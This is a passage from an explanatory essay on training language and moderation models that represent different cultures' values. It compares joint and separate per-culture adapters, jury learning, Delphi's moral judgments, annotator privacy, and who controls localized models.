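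The first is that the model's predictions form a single bell curve. Suppose half the people in a survey always answer 1, "strongly agree", and the other half always answer 4, "strongly disagree". The best single bell curve is centred on 2.5, even though nobody answers 2 or 3. But a language model gives each option its own probability. With ordinary training and no information about the person, its best prediction is 50% for answer 1, 50% for answer 4 and nothing in between, which reflects uncertainty about which half the person belongs to.

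The second assumption is that the model gets no information about who is answering. The appendix first defines the shared model as receiving the profile, then replaces it with a bell curve that ignores the profile. The theorem's remedy is to make the prediction depend on the group, which also happens when an ordinary model has the profile in its prompt.

It therefore matters whether the fully shared models in the experiment received the profiles, and the scores suggest they did. When Sun and colleagues removed both the routing and the profile from CuMA, accuracy fell to 32.15, about the same as the untrained model's 31.68. Full fine-tuning reached 45.54, which would be surprising for a model that had no information about the person. The appendix gives a prompt for WorldValuesBench that contains the profile and describes it as part of the training data, but doesn't confirm this for each method.

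In the same experiments, CuMA scored 47.08 with the person's profile only in the prompt and 44.26 with it only in the router. Both scores were at least 12 points higher than without the profile. Putting the profile in both places added 3.6 points over the prompt alone. Most of the benefit comes from conditioning on the profile, which a fully shared model can also do.

Keeping adapters separate may still help a little. When every user activated all eight adapters in different proportions, accuracy fell from 50.64 to 48.08. The drop is consistent with groups interfering with each other in shared weights, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do.

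### Why the results conflict

The table collects the average differences between joint and separate training. A positive number means that joint training did better.

| Comparison | Training data | Test | Joint minus separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Reworded survey | Mostly moderation | About −4% |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues, base Llama | Reworded survey | Moderation | +0.2 points |
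| Adilazuarda and colleagues, instruction-tuned Llama | Reworded survey | Moderation | +6.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama | Plain survey | Moderation | −3.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama | Reworded survey | Moderation | +2.2 points |
| Xu and colleagues, Llama, all data | The model's own answers | Survey questions | +0.5 points |
| *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, Llama | Human judgments | Value questions | +2.6 points |

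Joint training's lead over separate training depends heavily on the base model. When Adilazuarda and colleagues changed only the version of Llama, that lead grew from almost nothing to 6.6 points. A model that already follows instructions has different things to learn from the same examples than a model that doesn't.

The effect of joint training depends on the content of each culture's data as well as the amount. In the survey experiments, every culture answers the same questions, so joint training gives the model for Turkey other countries' answers but no new topics. Those answers could teach it how Turkey differs from Germany, or they could blur the difference. Pooling has more to offer with the PlurVA data, where each country's questions were different, because the Chinese and Indonesian examples could help with Sri Lanka by covering situations that its own examples lack.

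A joint adapter also usually gets more training in total, because its data includes every culture's examples. None of these comparisons separates the effect of this extra training from the effect of learning about other cultures. One possible control, based on Orlikowski and colleagues' test with shuffled groups, would be to train a joint adapter with the country names randomly reassigned. If it still beat the separate adapters, its advantage would have to come from the extra training rather than from anything about the countries.

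Chance could explain the differences in several rows of the table. In Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs, a joint adapter's F1 on one task had a standard deviation of 14 points, which is larger than any difference in the table. Most other teams report only a single result or an average without its spread.

The tests also measure different things. F1 on a moderation task depends on how readily a model flags posts and whether it answers in the right format, so its score can rise without the model getting closer to a culture's values. Survey questions measure values more directly, but a model that predicts a country's answers well may still fail to predict which jokes people there would report.

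Several of these experiments reduce a country to one answer. Xu and colleagues score models against the most common answer, so a country split 51 to 49 counts the same as one split 99 to 1. A model can get a perfect score and contradict almost half the population on every question. Li and colleagues simplify their training data in a similar way, using each culture's average answer. On such tests, joint and separate models could score the same even if only one of them had learned the minority's views. WorldValuesBench comes closer to measuring whether a model has learned those views because it scores predictions of individual people's answers, but none of these studies used it to compare a joint model with separate ones.

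## Who chooses the value system and who controls the model

In most comparisons of joint and separate training, the researchers specified which culture the system should serve. A real platform has to decide that for every post. Suppose someone writes a friendly sentence in Turkish, adds an OK emoji, and the post appears on a phone in Chicago. The head for Turkey predicts "offensive" and the head for the United States predicts "fine". Both predictions may be right for their own groups, but the platform has to either show the post or hide it.

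### Four rules for one post

The platform could go by the author's culture, the reader's culture, local law, or the verdict of a panel it has chosen.

| Rule | Result for the post | How the rule can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Author's culture | Hidden everywhere, if the platform takes the author to be Turkish | The author grew up in Chicago and means "fine" |
| Reader's culture | Visible in the United States, hidden in Turkey | The reader in Chicago grew up in Turkey and sees a homophobic insult |
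| Law of the place | Visible, unless a law or court order covers it | The post is legal, but most of its readers find it offensive |
| Chosen panel | Depends on who is on the panel | The panel leaves out the people the post affects |

CultureManager's router comes close to the author's-culture rule, because it predicts a culture from the text. For this post it would probably select Turkey, wherever the author lives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments included no tasks involving several cultures at once, and a Turkish post on an American phone is such a task.

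Under the reader's-culture rule, the same post can stay up in one country and be removed in another. But location is a poor guide to the culture of a Turkish post's readers. Most people in Chicago who can read Turkish probably have some connection to Turkey, so a head trained on labels from Americans in general could be wrong for them. If the platform translates the post automatically, the audience can also include people who don't read Turkish.

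The law only settles whether the platform must remove a post, which leaves open what to do with most offensive posts. The "place" is also ambiguous, since the author, the reader and the company may be in three different countries.

A wrong guess harms different people depending on its direction. Hiding a harmless post harms the author, and showing an insult harms the reader. Suppose the first mistake costs 1 and the second costs c, and p is the probability that the reader will take the emoji as an insult. Hiding the post then costs 1 − p on average and showing it costs cp, so the platform should hide it when

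p > 1/(1 + c)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the platform should hide the post when p is above 50%. If showing an insult is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. When p is 30% for a reader, the right decision depends on c. A better prediction head can improve the estimate of p, but somebody still has to choose c.

### A panel chosen by the operator

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a way to make the choice of panel explicit. It works as follows:

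1. The operator describes who should fill each of twelve seats, for example "a Black woman" or "a conservative".
2. The system picks annotators at random from the dataset who fit those descriptions.
3. It predicts how each of them would rate the post and averages the ratings.
4. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and takes the median result. It also reports how many of the juries would have decided differently.

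The OK sign shows how much a jury's make-up can matter. All five raters for Turkey called the sign offensive, as did one of the five for the United States. Suppose every juror for Turkey would vote "offensive" and each juror for the United States has a 20% chance of doing so. If the operator gives each country six seats, 74% of juries would have a majority for "offensive". If the operator gives Turkey four seats and the United States eight, only 20% would, even though people's opinions are the same.

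The operator can also assign some jury seats by topic, for example by adding women when a post is about women's rights. Another tool searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. The model learns a vector for each annotator and each demographic group, rather than a separate head for each person, and combines these vectors with the encoder's representation of the comment.

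On new comments, a model that predicted the same rating for every annotator was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding demographic information reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61, about twice as large an improvement. Some of the gain probably arises because annotators differ in strictness, since Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply shifting the predictions up or down for each annotator made them far more accurate.

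Jury learning also made the error more even across groups. The single-answer model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 with jury learning.

To find out what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to design one for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 31.5 times as many non-binary members and 2.9 times as many non-White members as the pool behind the ordinary classifier, which was 74% White. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments attacked.

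On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, with more reversals on divisive comments. But this figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a different panel, because the comparison also changed the model. Jury learning predicts ratings differently, so even a jury with the same make-up as the original pool would have reversed some decisions. The researchers could have measured how many by running such a jury. They also didn't test whether members of a real community would prefer the new decisions.

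Gordon and colleagues warn that the operator who chooses the jury can leave out a relevant group on purpose, or choose racist jurors by accident, and the model will reproduce the jurors' racism. A company could also blame the jury for an unpopular decision instead of defending a policy. They argue that the organisation using the classifier remains responsible for what it does, and they recommend publishing the make-up of the jury and letting the public try other juries.

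Jury learning only loosely resembles a courtroom jury. Real jurors discuss the case, and in American courts the two sides argue over who may serve. In jury learning, one person can choose the whole jury, and its members never hear each other's reasons. Some groups can't be included at all. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the seats that the moderators requested because the dataset had too few people with that combination of characteristics.

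### Predicting moral opinions and deciding what to do

Even a fair panel only predicts what people think. A public argument over whether a machine should act on such predictions began after the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released Delphi in October 2021. This language model reads a short description of a situation and returns a moral judgment, such as "it's rude". It was trained on 1.7 million judgments, mostly by American crowdworkers.

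Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave the Delphi model three questionnaires that psychologists use to study morals. They rephrased the statements to suit the model and, for two of the questionnaires, averaged its responses over several wordings of each statement. Its answers ranked personal autonomy above religion and community, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. It agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with none that justified harming someone for the greater good.

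Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the morals of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who seem to have supplied most of its training labels. The evidence is only suggestive. For some of the training data, the researchers knew only that the annotators worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Delphi also departed from this profile in several tests. It judged it wrong to put ketchup on a Caesar salad, and it condemned a family for eating their dog after a car had killed it, although people whose morals centre on autonomy and harm usually don't find this wrong.

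Delphi gives one answer to each question, which also leaves out the views of large groups within the United States. The version that Fraser and colleagues tested called abortion acceptable, but 39% of Americans in a 2021 poll thought it should be illegal in all or most cases. A model with several heads could represent both views.

Fraser and colleagues consider improvements of this kind, including multi-task models of annotator disagreement, and argue that they would still not establish how a machine should act. Even a correct prediction that 70% of people think an action is right and 30% think it is wrong does not determine what the machine should do. In a large online experiment about driverless cars, most participants preferred that a car hit overweight people rather than athletes. Engineers should not build this preference into a car, even if a model could predict it perfectly.

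Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a system that gives moral judgments is prescriptive, even if its makers only meant to describe opinion. In their view, ethics develops through debate and dissent, so an average of present opinions can't replace it. They add that nobody can hold a model responsible for its judgments.

The usual tests of such models don't resolve these objections. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. The evaluations focused mainly on whether a model matches human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios, and a match may be weak evidence that the model is fit for real use.

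The objection is weaker for content moderation than for driverless cars, because predictions of offence describe part of the harm a platform wants to prevent. If people in Turkey take the OK sign as an insult, showing it to them hurts some of them. But offence isn't the only thing that matters. If most people in a country would be offended by a wedding photo of two men, the model's head for that country could predict this correctly, and hiding the photo could still be wrong, because the couple has an interest in being able to post it.

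### Limits that apply under every head

Delphi's makers give the best reply in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They accept that a model trained on people's judgments will also learn their prejudices, but they defend learning from examples because abstract rules often conflict in real situations. For example, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people when the truth would hurt a loved one's feelings.

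Jiang and colleagues' solution follows the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgments about particular cases. He later added that people should use principles of justice to correct those judgments, and use the judgments to revise the principles, a process philosophers call "reflective equilibrium". Delphi learns only from judgments, so Jiang and colleagues experimented with ways of adding principles.

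Delphi's developers first tested it against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 statements of rights with 213 kinds of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with one of these statements. Delphi got 1.3% of the 8,094 combinations wrong, and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. The overall error rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said "should have" instead of "have", so some of the errors may have been accurate descriptions of rights that people are denied in practice.

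The team then collected judgments on questions that Delphi had answered badly in its public demo, many of them about social justice. Training on these judgments reduced the error rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. Jiang and colleagues say this approximates imposing a principle from above, because they selected the questions but crowdworkers still supplied the answers.

They also built a hybrid system that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that best fits them all. The rules are not absolute. For example, the rule against killing counts against shooting a bear, but the system rates shooting a bear to save a child as neutral.

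A platform could take a stricter approach and apply a small set of rules before it consults any head:

decision = the shared rule's verdict, if a shared rule applies; otherwise, the chosen head's verdict

A shared rule might require removing threats of violence, whatever a group's head predicts. It might also forbid removing some posts, such as the wedding photo. Such a rule seems better than relying only on extra training data, because Delphi still made mistakes about some human rights after that training.

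Such rules are most justified when a judgment harms people who have little influence over it. A head for a country mostly reflects the majority there, and a persecuted minority may have supplied few or none of its labels. Changing the head's training data would help only if the people who control the head wanted to protect that minority.

The case against shared rules is that somebody has to write them, and people in some countries will see them as foreign values under another name. Appealing to human rights doesn't remove the disagreement. The Universal Declaration protects both freedom of expression and people's honour and reputation, so it doesn't settle what to do about an insulting joke. And if the list of shared rules keeps growing, the model eventually gives everyone the same answers again.

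A short list therefore seems easier to defend than no list or a long one. The OK emoji should not be on it, because whether the sign insults anyone depends on local convention, which the heads are meant to handle. Delphi shows the errors that can result from ignoring such conventions. It correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also classified eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive.

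### Who can change a group's values

Separate models don't automatically give communities control, because one company can own all of them. The table therefore distinguishes how a model is built from who runs it.

| | Shared encoder, platform runs all heads | Separate models, platform runs them | Separate models, local organisations run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change or remove a group's values? | The platform | The platform | The local organisation |
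| What can one faulty update break? | Every group's results, if it changes the encoder | One group's results | One group's results |
| Who holds the annotators' labels? | The platform | The platform | The local organisation |
| Who answers to local law? | The platform | The platform | The local organisation, and usually also the platform that shows the posts |

Separation by itself improves only the second row. The other three depend on who runs the model. Local organisations that train their own heads on a published encoder would get most of the benefits in the last column, although an encoder update could still affect all of them.

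With central control, a platform can reduce a group's influence without deleting its head. *Dealing with Disagreements* warns against misusing the model by giving less weight to heads that often dissent. In the invented OK emoji example with five annotators, A and B agreed with the majority label every time, C and E half the time, and D on one post out of three. If the platform weighted each head by its rate of agreement, D and E's combined share of the vote would fall from 40% to 25%. If it kept only the three heads that agree most often, it would drop D altogether.

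Such a change could raise the model's score on majority labels, so it would look like an improvement on the usual test. Members of a small group might notice only that the platform had become worse at recognising insults against them. Publishing the weights, as Gordon and colleagues recommend for juries, would make the change visible. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would also help.

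Local control protects a country from decisions made abroad, but it doesn't protect everyone in the country. A government or a national company could train the country's head on labels from the majority alone. Because people within a country disagree far more than country averages differ, one official head would override the values of many residents. A minority might even prefer a foreign platform if it gave their views more weight than the local authorities do.

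Conditioning also makes it easier to obey local law. When a court in one country bans a kind of post, a platform with a head for each country can change just that country's head, while a platform with one model and one global policy has to change the policy for everybody or add exceptions. Separate heads keep one country's ban from spreading to the rest of the world, but they also make censorship easier. A government that wants to suppress criticism can ask the platform to adjust its country's head, and users elsewhere may never find out.

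It can also be unclear who is to blame for a mistake. If the platform hides the Turkish post in Chicago, the cause could be the head, the rule that selected it, or the decision to hide whatever the head flags. A different organisation could be in charge of each. An author who wants to appeal needs one of them to accept responsibility, and the platform is the obvious candidate because it hid the post.

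### What a head reveals about a person

A head trained on one annotator's labels can predict that annotator's opinions on posts they have never seen. Anyone with access to the head could give it jokes about religion or criticism of a government and see the annotator's likely reaction. This can be dangerous for the annotator, who agreed only to label some posts for pay.

*Dealing with Disagreements* recommends considering the number of annotators before using the method, because individuals are easier to identify in a small pool. It describes this as especially important for hate speech, where people may not want to be linked to their labels. But the paper also recommends that data providers release individual labels when they can, anonymously and with appropriate consent, because nobody can train annotator-specific heads without them.

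Removing names isn't always enough to keep annotators anonymous, because jury learning uses their personal characteristics, and a combination of these can identify someone. In the test data that Gordon and colleagues used, 54 of 11,262 annotators were conservative Hispanic men. Suppose someone also knew each man's age in four bands, his education in four levels, whether he was a parent and whether religion was important to him. There are 64 possible combinations of these, so on average there is less than one man for each. Many of the 54 would be the only person with their combination.

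Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about this risk and drawing on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a model behaves almost the same whether or not any one person's data went into it. This guarantee suits a head for thousands of people but conflicts with the purpose of a personal head, which should behave very differently without its annotator's labels.

Clusters protect privacy better than personal heads, and larger clusters protect it better than small ones. But larger clusters also hide more of the disagreement among their members. This conflict between protecting privacy and showing disagreement is greatest for small minorities, because a majority vote is most likely to erase their views and their members are the easiest to identify.

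### What companies and governments do now

OpenAI already adapts one global model to individual countries. Its *Our approach to localization*, from February 2026, describes the goal as localized AI systems that still benefit from "a global, frontier-level model". The approach closely resembles the 2021 proposal, although it is for a chatbot instead of a moderation model. In Estonia, OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods, and it is exploring pilots with other countries.

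A curriculum is fairly easy to localize because a school system has an official one. This kind of pilot can't show whether the model handles moral disagreements among Estonians well, or which side its answers favor.

The work is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects with countries or regions. Not all of its agreements are about values. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a memorandum with the government of Chile on using AI in public administration, training civil servants and helping local startups. A US Department of Commerce programme that promotes American exports supports the partnership.

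OpenAI also sets some limits that apply everywhere. In an explanation of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI promises never to use system messages "to intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT. System messages are instructions that a model receives before the user's first question, so they would be a convenient way to localize a chatbot. The promise resembles a shared rule that no head can override, but it wouldn't by itself bind a ministry that builds its own service on the same model.

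The same explanation gives a reason for not training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. That would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is reasonable, but a company that offers localized models still has to make some such judgments, including which government or organisation may speak for a country and which of its requests to refuse.

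According to OpenAI, governments consistently say that they want sovereign AI they can build with the company, and that translation alone is not enough. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this account because it sells the model that governments would adapt.

Others want alternatives to the large American and Chinese suppliers. The journalist Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* that developers, startup founders and major companies are trying to build models in languages other than English and Mandarin. One reason for wanting a choice, quoted in the headline, is that "you don't want to be tethered to anybody else".

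That argument is about dependence, and it applies even if a foreign model represents local values perfectly. A supplier can raise its prices, change the model or withdraw the service, and its own government can order it to stop providing the service. A government with these concerns has a reason to pay for a national model even where joint training gives better results.

A country doesn't necessarily have to train its own model from scratch. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the country can keep its own copy and train local adapters on it. The developer can't switch off or alter that copy, but the country would have to maintain it.
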